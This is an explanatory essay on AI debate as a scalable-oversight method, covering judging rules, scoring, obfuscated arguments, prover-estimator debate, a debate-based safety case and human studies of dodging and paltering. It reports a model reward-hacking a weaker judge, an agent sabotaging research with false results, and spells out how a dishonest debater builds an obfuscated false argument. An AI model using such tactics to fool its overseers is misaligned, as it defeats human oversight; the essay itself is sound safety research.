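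Comparison also helps with approximations. Suppose the honest debater says that nine-tenths of a solid floating ice cube is under water. The figure is about 92% (90 of the 98 cubic centimetres in 90 grams of ice), so a strict judge might have to call his answer false. It is still clearly better than "about half". If his opponent offers 92% instead, he can accept her figure, since it doesn't help her case.

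An answer can also be true but incomplete. If asked why the water level doesn't change when the ice melts, the honest debater might say that the ice turns into the same weight of water. This leaves out Archimedes' principle, so it doesn't explain why the weight matters. But it is better than saying that the meltwater fills the space left by the air, and a judge who is asked which answer is better can choose it without deciding how much an answer must include to count as correct.

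For some questions, it makes little sense to look for the true answer. Kovařík and Carey thought AI systems could debate questions such as what the solution to a set of equations is, which restaurant to visit tonight, and which of two immigration policies is better for society. A solution to the equations is right or wrong, but a restaurant can only be a better or worse choice than another.

### What makes an answer better?

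A judge who asks which answer is better needs a standard, and "accurate and helpful" may not be specific enough. Suppose one debater recommends an excellent restaurant an hour away and the other recommends a decent one next door. Both describe their restaurants accurately, and which recommendation is more helpful depends on how hungry the person asking is.

Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human and AI debaters, said in a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that he thought people could agree on reasonable general norms for judging truthfulness. But people want different things, he argued, so a debater has to understand what a particular person values to know which arguments are relevant, and no single debater can do this for everyone. People can also be wrong about what they want. Michael was arguing that a method for getting truthful answers would not be enough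 to align AI systems with human intentions, but his argument is also a reason to doubt that judges will agree on which answer is better.

A judge may also mistake a more pleasing answer for a better one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge model. In one version, the judge assessed a single solution. In the other, it saw two and picked the one it judged better, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared solutions, because the judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness. The researchers had thought that a judge that could see a correct solution might be harder to fool with a wrong one.

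This preliminary experiment suggests that comparison alone doesn't protect a judge. Nobody argued for or against either solution, so it is much weaker evidence about debates, where an opponent can explain what is wrong with the more attractive answer.

Asking which answer is better can make vague questions easier to handle. If the question is whether viruses are alive, a debater can answer that they reproduce but only inside living cells, and a judge may sensibly prefer this to "yes" or "no". A commenter raised this example in response to Barnes and colleagues and suggested letting people drop questions that have no real answer, but noted that debates might then produce many uninformative ties.

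### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues made the comparison easier by telling judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. They wrote "exactly one" in the rules but "at least one" in their explanation of them. The second wording fits the aim of debate better, because successful training would produce two honest debaters. A judge who thinks exactly one of them is honest will keep looking for a lie when neither has told one.

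The assumption doesn't have to be true for debate to work. Barnes and colleagues argued that it is enough if the judge prefers an honest debater more than half of the time against every dishonest strategy. Suppose the figure is 55%. Two honest debaters each win half of the time. If one starts to lie, it wins only 45% of the time, so neither has a reason to start. If both are dishonest, at least one wins no more than half of the time and could win 55% by becoming honest. Honesty is therefore the only stable strategy, however badly the judge handles debates between two liars.

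That argument applies to the end of training. Early on, both debaters make mistakes, and the assumption can mislead the judge. After catching one debater in a lie, the judge will take the other to be honest, and may reward an answer that is just as wrong. The judge will also accept anything the debaters agree on. If both are copies of a model whose answer is that the bubble makes the ice displace more water, the judge will accept this as true.

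Barnes and colleagues also worried that judges might reward complete honesty but not reliably reward a debater for being less dishonest. A system that makes five false claims per debate instead of ten has improved. If it doesn't win more often as a result, training won't reinforce the improvement, and the system may never discover that complete honesty wins.

A commenter thought that the rewards might still favour honesty. If many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more blatantly will usually be caught first. Suppose one debater says something the judge can recognise as false in 20% of rounds, and the other in 10%. In the rounds where only one of them does, it is the first debater about 69% of the time, so the more honest debater wins most of these debates. The commenter added that this depends a lot on how much judges reward debaters for being right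 about irrelevant details.

### When both answers are wrong

In July 2020, abramdemski considered telling the judge to favour whichever answer seems more likely to be true after hearing both sides, which may be the most natural instruction. He argued that a judge who follows it gives poor feedback throughout training. Early on, when both debaters argue badly, a lie by one is little evidence that the other's answer is right, so the judge will often ignore the lie and not reward the debater who exposed it.

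A different problem appears later if one debater answers first and the other has to give a different answer. A well-trained first debater will almost always give the right answer. Once the judge expects this, the second debater's objections do little to sway the judge, and the first debater can win with careless arguments.

Paul Christiano replied that, in practice, the OpenAI team told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. A debater whose arguments were simple enough to support conclusively in the rounds available usually beat one who relied on claims that someone could just as reasonably deny. So a judge could reward good arguments without first having an opinion about the answer.

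This still doesn't tell the judge what to do when both debaters argue clearly for wrong answers. For a model to improve, the judge has to reward the more useful of the two mistakes, and Michael called the question of how to pick it "a little bit underexplored". He pointed out that experiments had mostly shown debate making judges more accurate, whereas the goal is to train models to give more accurate answers. He expected the problem to be solvable, but thought it might take much more human feedback and computing power.

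It can be easy to say which of two wrong numbers is better. There are 8 primes up to 20, so 9 is closer than 12. Explanations are harder to rank. Suppose the question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater says that the level stays the same because the air dissolves. The other says that the level falls because a floating object displaces its own weight, and the cube gets much lighter when the air escapes. The first debater has the right conclusion for the wrong reason, while the second starts from the right principle but greatly overestimates the weight of the air. The judge would encourage lucky guesses by rewarding the first and false conclusions by rewarding the second.

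One way to limit the damage is to shrink the reward when neither answer is good. In another reply to abramdemski, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the judge state how likely each answer is to be correct. Each debater would then receive the probability for their own answer minus that for their opponent's. If the judge gives two bad answers 10% and 4%, the winner receives 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for a good answer that beats a hopeless one.

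The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a similar reward. If the judge is 75% confident that one debater's answer is correct, that debater gets a small reward and the other gets a small penalty. This reward also distinguishes narrow wins from clear ones. But if the judge's confidence in the two answers has to add up to 100%, the judge can't say both are probably wrong.

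The judge could also declare a draw. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

### Why picking a winner fails for probabilities

When an honest debater has to give a probability, asking the judge which answer is better can reward exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano imagined a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. In the 98% of cases where the claim turns out to be true, the judge prefers the dishonest debater's estimate because it was closer. A system that learns to win as often as possible will therefore learn to overstate its confidence.

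Their solution was to train debaters to maximise a score instead of the number of wins. Under a logarithmic score, each debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The difference between the two scores measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater over the other, in units called nats.

| Outcome | Chance | Closer estimate | Honest score minus dishonest score |
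|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | 99.99% | ln(0.98 / 0.9999) ≈ −0.020 |
| The claim is false | 2% | 98% | ln(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 5.298 |

The honest debater loses 0.020 nats in the 98% of cases where the claim is true and gains 5.298 nats in the 2% where it is false, so he gains about 0.086 nats on average.

The same holds for other probabilities. If the true probability is p and the rival says q, the honest debater's average gain is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so no other estimate scores better on average than the honest one. Scoring rules with this property are called "proper".

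A proper score rewards honesty on average, but training may need many debates before that advantage shows. In a batch of 50 independent claims that are each 98% likely to be true, there is about a 36% chance that all of them are true. A debater who overstated its confidence would then outscore an honest one on every claim in the batch.

Computing the score also requires knowing the outcome, which in a debate usually means relying on the judge's opinion. Small errors in that opinion can matter a lot. Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest arguments and found that the largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and his opponent says 96%. If the judge's confidence is used as the outcome, the honest debater scores higher only when the judge is about 99% sure that the step is right. Barnes and Christiano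 thought it was probably unreasonable to expect judges to be this confident, although honest debaters would often need them to be.

### Answers that depend on each other

Giving each claim its own probability can misrepresent what a debater believes. In the invoice debate, the dishonest debater says the first four invoices come to $50 and the last four to $52, for a total of $102. Suppose the honest debater has seen a bank statement showing a total of $92 but hasn't seen the individual invoices. He knows her two figures can't both be right, but he doesn't know which one is wrong.

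If he gives each figure a 50% chance, he seems to accept a 25% chance that both are right and the total is $102. He actually thinks this is impossible. Barnes and Christiano's solution was conditioning. When either debater answers one of her questions, they assume that her answers to her own earlier questions are correct. He now says that her first figure has a 50% chance of being right, and that if it is right, her second has no chance. (In practice he should say slightly more than 0%, because the logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong.)

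Conditioning lets him say what he knows without pretending to know where the mistake is. He still has to persuade the judge that the total is $92, because this total is his only reason for rejecting her second figure.

### One proposal or two?

In the original proposal, both debaters answer the question, and the one whose answer the judge approves gets the reward. Several later protocols have a proposer and a critic instead. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one AI system answers and another debates whether the answer is correct. Li and colleagues also describe debate as an argument about whether a single output is correct. In these protocols, the judge is again deciding whether an answer is right instead of whether it is better than another, at least for the main answer.

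A single proposal has the advantage that the debaters don't need to start with different answers. abramdemski worried that two copies of the same model would often choose the same answer, leaving the judge with nothing to compare. This could happen late in training or early, when the shared answer may well be wrong. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, suggested sampling new answers until the debaters disagree, or rewarding variety early in training and gradually removing the reward. Kosoy preferred yes-or-no questions with assigned sides. But abramdemski reported the objection that many such questions have answers like "it depends", and that the debates may become arguments about interpretation.

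He also relayed an idea from Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment theorist. The two debaters could defend answers to entirely different questions, attack each other's case, and let the judge decide who did better. They would rarely have the same answer. But the judge would be comparing how well the debaters defended their answers, and the one with the easier question might have an advantage.

Another advantage of a single proposal is that the judge can reject it. A judge who must choose between two wrong answers always rewards one of them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed answer, and both debaters could win or lose. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, judges accepted incorrect answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.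 This pattern is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

These results come from programming problems and logic puzzles, for which "correct" has a precise meaning. Even then, correctness can be hard to judge. In DeepMind's experiments on mathematics, the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was right. A critic might expose a flaw in the reasoning, but flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. The judge might then have to solve the problem independently, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

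A judge asked whether a restaurant recommendation or a research report is correct would first have to decide what "correct" means, and comparative judging was meant to avoid that difficulty. A critic could also find something wrong with almost any long report. Under the 2020 rules, debaters who dispute an answer must offer an alternative, and a critic could do the same for the main proposal. The judge could then ask whether the critic's version is better, rather than whether the original has any faults. DeepMind's comparison between judging one solution and judging two had no critic, so it doesn't show which approach works better in a debate.

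## Do these rules make false arguments easy to refute?

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a rule against each of the tactics described so far, but they still didn't think debate was reliable. A dishonest debater could answer every question, use each word in one sense, and draw no misleading inferences, yet still defend a false answer by breaking it into so many steps that nobody could find the false step. They called this an obfuscated argument.

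An evasive debater hides from the judge a flaw that her opponent can see. In the invoice debate, the honest debater knew that the last four invoices came to $42, so he always knew which claim to attack. With an obfuscated argument, he knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. The dishonest debater doesn't know either, so no rule can make her reveal it.

Barnes and Christiano gave the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has some. The dishonest debater says it has none. She picks a number X and claims there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor. The security of RSA encryption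 depends on nobody being able to do this.

### One false claim among 1,024

A construction in formal logic shows how little work such an argument takes. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that seems about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. She then argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true (A ⇒ F).

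Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The honest debater has a 50% chance of challenging the false one.

If he challenges the first claim, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and splits A into B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If he challenges the second, she splits it the same way, using a statement C. Again, only one of the four claims she might have to defend is false.

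| A | B | C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | B ⇒ A |
| False | False | Either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| True | Either | True | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | Either | False | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

She uses B ⇒ A instead of B because B might be false even if A is true, which would add a second error for him to find. This way, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true claim and one false claim.

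After ten levels there are 1,024 possible final claims, and one of them is false. The dishonest debater doesn't have to write them all out, because the debate follows a single path and needs only ten uncertain statements. If the honest debater guesses at every split, his chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024. Recursion payments don't help him. If he gets 100 points for a win and loses 2 for each choice of topic, he gives up 20 points for an expected gain of about a tenth of a point.

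The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends those claims the same way. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so this is mostly the team's own judgment. They also suspected that AI models might be better at the tactic than people, who don't find it natural.

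### Why the judge can't tell the two cases apart

If the judge requires a critic to point out a specific mistake or lose, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge instead accepts the claim that some step must be wrong, a dishonest critic can defeat any long, correct argument.

A judge learns very little by checking a few steps. Ten final claims chosen at random will all be right if the argument is honest, but they will also all be right 99% of the time if it is the obfuscated argument with 1,024 final claims. After finding ten correct claims, a judge who began with no opinion would be only 50.2% confident that the argument was honest.

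Judges can't identify the dishonest argument by its length either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest physics arguments. One had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge. An honest debater may have found the answer by intuition, but to convince a layperson, they have to replace that intuition with many small steps, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the whole case.

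The meta-question isn't enough to refute a false argument, because the dishonest debater's claims would support her answer if they were all true. Cross-examination isn't enough either, because copies of her will consistently confirm what she meant and don't know where the error is.

The honest debater's best hope is to convince the judge that a competent critic would have found any error in his argument. He could probably do this for RSA-2048, because checking a proof that the primality test works is much easier than factoring a huge number, so Barnes and Christiano didn't expect that example to be a serious problem. In physics, the two debaters' arguments can look equally hard to check, and even mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

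### What debaters with limits can establish

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could manage with less, because a model might understand a subject well enough to go straight to the relevant part of an enormous argument. They came to think this was too optimistic.

If the debaters can do only feasible computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, a conclusion is in MA if it has a proof that is short enough to write out and that a feasible algorithm can check using some random choices.

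This limit excludes a lot of what experts know. An expert is often right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. The expert's reasoning is short because it uses concepts the expert may have learned to trust through experience. An argument that doesn't use those concepts may be so long that the expert is no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

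Longer arguments can still be trustworthy if they are robust, meaning that they would fail only if many steps were wrong. If such an argument did fail, random checks would have a good chance of finding one of the errors. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument that is short enough or robust enough.

### Writing out the whole argument

A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and quote from each other's during the debate. The response was that this would work only if the arguments were short enough.

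Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate makes a similar trade-off. One debater writes out every step, and the other names a step that is wrong. The dishonest debater can't respond by inventing new sub-claims that are harder to assess, so an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

People may disagree about whether a step is right, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for uncertain judgments. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any with clear flaws. It might estimate that 75% of people would call one study flawed. If its opponent disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with it.

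This version requires that small errors in the estimates have little effect on the final answer. The average answer to a survey meets this condition, but whether an odd number of people said "yes" does not, because one mistake would change it. The number of people the judge must ask doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with the constants in the published protocol it is in the millions, even if the computation doesn't magnify errors at all. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

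The more serious limitation is that someone has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the protocol, points out that an AI system may use learned shortcuts to reach an answer in far fewer steps than a person could follow. If it takes a million steps, and each would take another million to explain, the full explanation has a trillion steps. Writing out the short version and explaining only the step that the opponent disputes would take about two million, but this brings back recursion, which makes obfuscation possible again.

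The post considers a way to expose a debater who claims to know things it can't know. In the factoring example, the opponent could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the debater whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The opponent already knows the answer, so it can catch the copy bluffing. But for some hard problems, nobody knows how to create an example with a known answer. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". To count this against the debater, the judge would need to know that the new problem was about as hard as the original. According to the reply, nobody had found a plausible way to formalise this.

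### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

In the prover-estimator protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, says how likely things are to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the argument into a few sub-claims.
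3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover chooses one sub-claim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. This continues until the claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

The rules compare each probability with the one implied by the estimator's next set of probabilities, and the last one with the judge's verdict. If the two differ, the prover gains if she predicted the direction of the difference correctly and loses if she didn't. The amount depends on the size of the difference, and the estimator's score is always the opposite of hers. The prover also gets an initial reward if her answer agrees with the estimator's first assessment.

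Suppose a dishonest prover uses the argument with 1,024 final claims. The honest estimator says that F is false and that each of its two sub-claims has a 50% chance of being the wrong one. This chance halves each round, so after ten rounds he gives the final claim a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong. If the prover says this is too pessimistic, she is right 1,023 times out of 1,024 and gains 1/1,024 each time. The other time, she loses 1,023/1,024. On average she gains nothing, even though the estimator never finds the error.

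*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward in this way using computation "comparable" to the prover's. But the bound on the estimator's computation grows by a factor of 8 with each sub-claim the prover gives in a round. Ten sub-claims multiply it by about a billion, so the theorem is useful only when the prover gives few sub-claims per round.

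### Why the argument must be stable

A protocol that rejected everything would also stop obfuscated arguments, so an honest prover must be able to beat a dishonest estimator who doubts everything. The theorem guarantees this if the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and his argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't change the conclusion much.

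Suppose 8 out of 12 studies found a drug effective, and a prover claims that most did. If the estimator's probability for each study is off by at most 5 percentage points, her probability for the conclusion can be off by at most 20. This gives the argument a stability factor, ρ, of 4. If instead all 12 studies found the drug effective and the prover claims that all did, the same errors could add up to 60 points, so ρ is 12. With enough claims, a dishonest estimator could deny a true conclusion by doubting each claim slightly, which would leave the prover only small errors to catch.

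The honest prover's guaranteed advantage shrinks by a factor of ρ for each level of the argument. If each claim depends on two others both being true, ρ is 2. Ten levels then shrink the advantage by a factor of 1,024, and the guarantee is no better than that from checking final claims at random.

The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when they are unstable, so it rejects both. The paper suggests checking mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, with a computer program, and using debate for conclusions supported by many pieces of evidence. The questions people care about may not divide this way, because a scientific conclusion can rest on dozens of studies and still depend on one assumption about how researchers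 measured the result.

Researchers have publicly disagreed about how much the 2025 result shows. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. In her view, the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument. Another researcher suggested that most people who knew about the problem hadn't realised this, and that the result should be significant news to them.

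Barnes's description fits the problem as she and Christiano originally stated it, which was that the judge couldn't tell the two kinds of argument apart. The protocol does make obfuscation a poor strategy for a dishonest prover. How useful that is depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, and the theorem doesn't answer that question. (The main theorem in an earlier preprint also contained an error because of how it defined stability. Three of the six authors found and corrected it.)

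### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

The theorem is about average rewards and doesn't guarantee the right verdict in every debate. Its proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one through a series of corrections. Those corrections require the true answers, so the proof doesn't give a practical way to train such an estimator.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both debaters. They started with two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. After each batch of debates, they trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on the sub-claims. Every fifth batch, they also trained the prover to earn more reward.

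Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%.

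Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that the incentives in the theory don't reliably produce the intended behaviour in training, or their claim that the failures are structural rather than a result of scale. They also listed small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and a prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. They say in their abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

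The experiment also didn't test obfuscation. The debates were short, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment is better evidence that the protocol is hard to train than that dishonest provers can defeat it.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The company would use debate to train the agent to be honest, and keep training it this way while it worked. The researchers didn't think anyone could yet make a strong case this way, and wrote the sketch partly to identify what was missing.

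Their argument compares debate with a process, too large to run, that would expand every argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about each end point. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and those answers have to be correct in nearly all cases.

Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first requirement, because a single debate might miss a flaw that the full process would find. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, which required them to assume that the relevant arguments are stable. They weren't sure how to support that assumption and left the space for evidence blank. If the assumption fails, they expected the protocol to give no answer rather than a false one, which would make it less useful but not unsafe.

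The second requirement can fail even without obfuscation. A debater might equivocate between sub-claims, and a judge who saw them one at a time might approve them all. Buhl and colleagues noted that cross-examination avoids this but prover-estimator debate does not, and they hoped that a future protocol could combine the two. For now, prover-estimator debate is the best theoretical defence against obfuscation, but it has no rule against equivocation.

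The safety case also assumes that human judgments are good enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic mistakes, such as a bias that debaters can appeal to, would consistently reward wrong answers. Since a model would simulate the judges in most debates, the developer would have to show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model imitates people accurately. Buhl and colleagues suggested comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warned that the results might not apply to questions without known answers. They expected getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

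## How well do human judges detect evasion and misleading claims?

Debate can work even if judges make random mistakes, because honest debaters will win more often over many debates. A trick that fools most people most of the time is more dangerous. Psychologists have measured how often people fall for dodged questions and misleading but true statements, two tactics that OpenAI's dishonest debaters used. Their participants watched a political debate or negotiated over land, with nobody to expose the trick, so the results suggest how a judge might do without help from an honest debater.

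### Do listeners notice a dodged question?

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed 333 people a four-minute mock political debate. One speaker was asked about either universal health care or illegal drug use, and gave the same answer about health care in both versions. The viewers then had to pick which of four questions he had been asked. When he had answered the question, 85% picked correctly. When he had dodged it, only 45% did, and 40% thought the question had been about health care.

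The result depended on what the viewers were told to do. Of those given no particular instructions, 39% remembered the question he had dodged. The figure was 25% for viewers told to consider whether they liked the speakers, and 69% for those told to check whether the speakers answered their questions. Rogers and Norton suggested that people normally listen to form an impression of a speaker, which leaves them little attention for whether the answer is relevant.

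In another experiment by Rogers and Norton, with 288 people, some viewers could see the question on screen during the answer. This raised recall of the dodged question from 39% to 88%. Structured debate does something similar by starting each round with the exact claim and objection in dispute. The exact wording matters because a vague caption such as "the economy" might make dodging easier, as Rogers and Norton warned.

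Even listeners who remember the question may not rate a speaker lower for dodging it. In a study by Rogers and Norton, 243 people listened to a speaker and rated him from 1 to 6 on qualities such as honesty and likeability. He averaged 3.46 when his answer about health care addressed the question and 3.28 when the question was about drugs, a difference that wasn't significant. People who remembered the drugs question rated him no lower than people who had forgotten it. He did worse only when the question was about the War on Terror, averaging 2.75.

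Listeners can rate a speaker lower for answering a question clumsily than for dodging it smoothly. In another experiment with 275 people, the speaker scored 2.78 when he answered the right question with pauses and "um"s, and 3.24 when he fluently answered the wrong one. An honest debater who struggles to explain Archimedes' principle could lose to a more fluent opponent for the same reason.

These experiments may overstate the problem for judges of written debates, because they tested memory after a live performance, whereas a judge can scroll back. When 48 other people read the health care answer by itself, 94% could tell which question it fitted. But the judges in OpenAI's experiments also had a transcript, and still struggled to keep track of open questions. The dodges they faced were subtler. In the debate about uneven ice, the dishonest debater stalled by asking more questions about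 the ice, so she never visibly changed the subject.

### A true answer to a direct question

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues tested it in face-to-face negotiations. Each of 80 students played a landowner, and the buyer was a trained accomplice of the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer secretly planned to use it commercially.

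The instructions prompted every seller to ask whether the buyer planned a commercial development. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. The rest gave true but misleading replies, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's reply | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
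| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The misleading replies worked about as well as the lie. The sellers didn't seem to suspect anything, since they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally before they learned the buyer's real plan.

Chief Justice Burger thought that a lawyer could have cleared up Bronston's answer about Swiss bank accounts with one more question. These sellers had already asked about what they needed to know, so to ask a useful follow-up, they would have had to notice that the buyer had talked about the past instead of the future.

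Paltering also misled sellers in an online chat between 98 pairs of participants. When buyers were instructed to palter, 83% of sellers wrongly expected a residential development, compared with 38% when buyers were instructed to be honest. The second figure is high partly because only 51% of the buyers instructed to be honest told the truth, while 20% paltered.

People can recognise paltering if they know the facts. In a pilot study, Rogers and colleagues explained the term to 100 people and described several deceptions, including what the deceiver knew. On average, the participants correctly classified 2.58 out of 3 examples of paltering. So the sellers probably understood paltering well enough but lacked the fact that would have exposed it. An honest debater can supply that fact. The researchers didn't test a warning or a display like the question on the screen, so their study doesn't show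 what would help a judge without an honest debater.

(One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other research, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page about who collected the data for the paltering paper, three of her four co-authors said that she had been involved only in collecting data for a survey of executives. The fourth didn't know. None of the figures above come from that survey.)

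### Two arguments side by side

Researchers at New York University began testing debate on human judges with a very simple design. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to questions about passages of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Workers on Mechanical Turk then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All of them could look at the passage, some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments.

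Workers answered more accurately when they saw quotations, but adding arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers found the most tempting. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments.

Nearly a quarter of the 91 workers who answered a survey said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments. This didn't make them noticeably more or less accurate. Each extra ten words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for right answers weren't significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones, so preferring the longer argument didn't help workers find the right answer.

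The result may have been disappointing because the two writers had argued independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a counter-argument to each argument. The 16 judges, who were the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% with arguments and counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they had only the story and quotations. The difference wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the judges were wrong between 13% and 14% of the time with or without the arguments.

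This study did check for evasion, because the researchers worried that the writers, who earned bonuses for winning over the judges, might ignore the arguments they were supposed to answer. In the counter-arguments for four stories, 90% of those supporting the right answer and 85% of those supporting the wrong one clearly responded to the opposing argument. This isn't surprising, because the writers were explicitly told to respond. The check also didn't measure whether the judges noticed when a writer failed to do so. Parrish and colleagues saw some writers defend wrong answers by lying or taking facts out of context, but didn't report how often this happened or whether it persuaded the judges.

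The judges in both studies could look at the story, so they depended less on the debaters than a judge who can't check anything. But they couldn't ask questions or wait for another reply. A single counter-argument may contain a good objection, but the judge doesn't learn whether the other side can answer it.

### When the other side can reply

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions from the same collection but didn't let the judges see the stories. Most of the 19 participants were members of New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of highlighted quotations that the judge knew were word for word from the story. The judge could comment, ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

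The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one person who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant had twice as much space per turn, so the judge received about as much text per round as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for the consultancies.

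This is better evidence for debate than either of the earlier studies, but the gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The conditions also weren't fully comparable, because the researchers added consultancy partway through and the participants changed over time. The OpenAI team had wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. That may have been nearly impossible here, since some questions were flawed and Michael and colleagues estimated the best achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

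They then went through every wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, sometimes with more than one label. These were some of the problems in debates:

| Problem | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater didn't use important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
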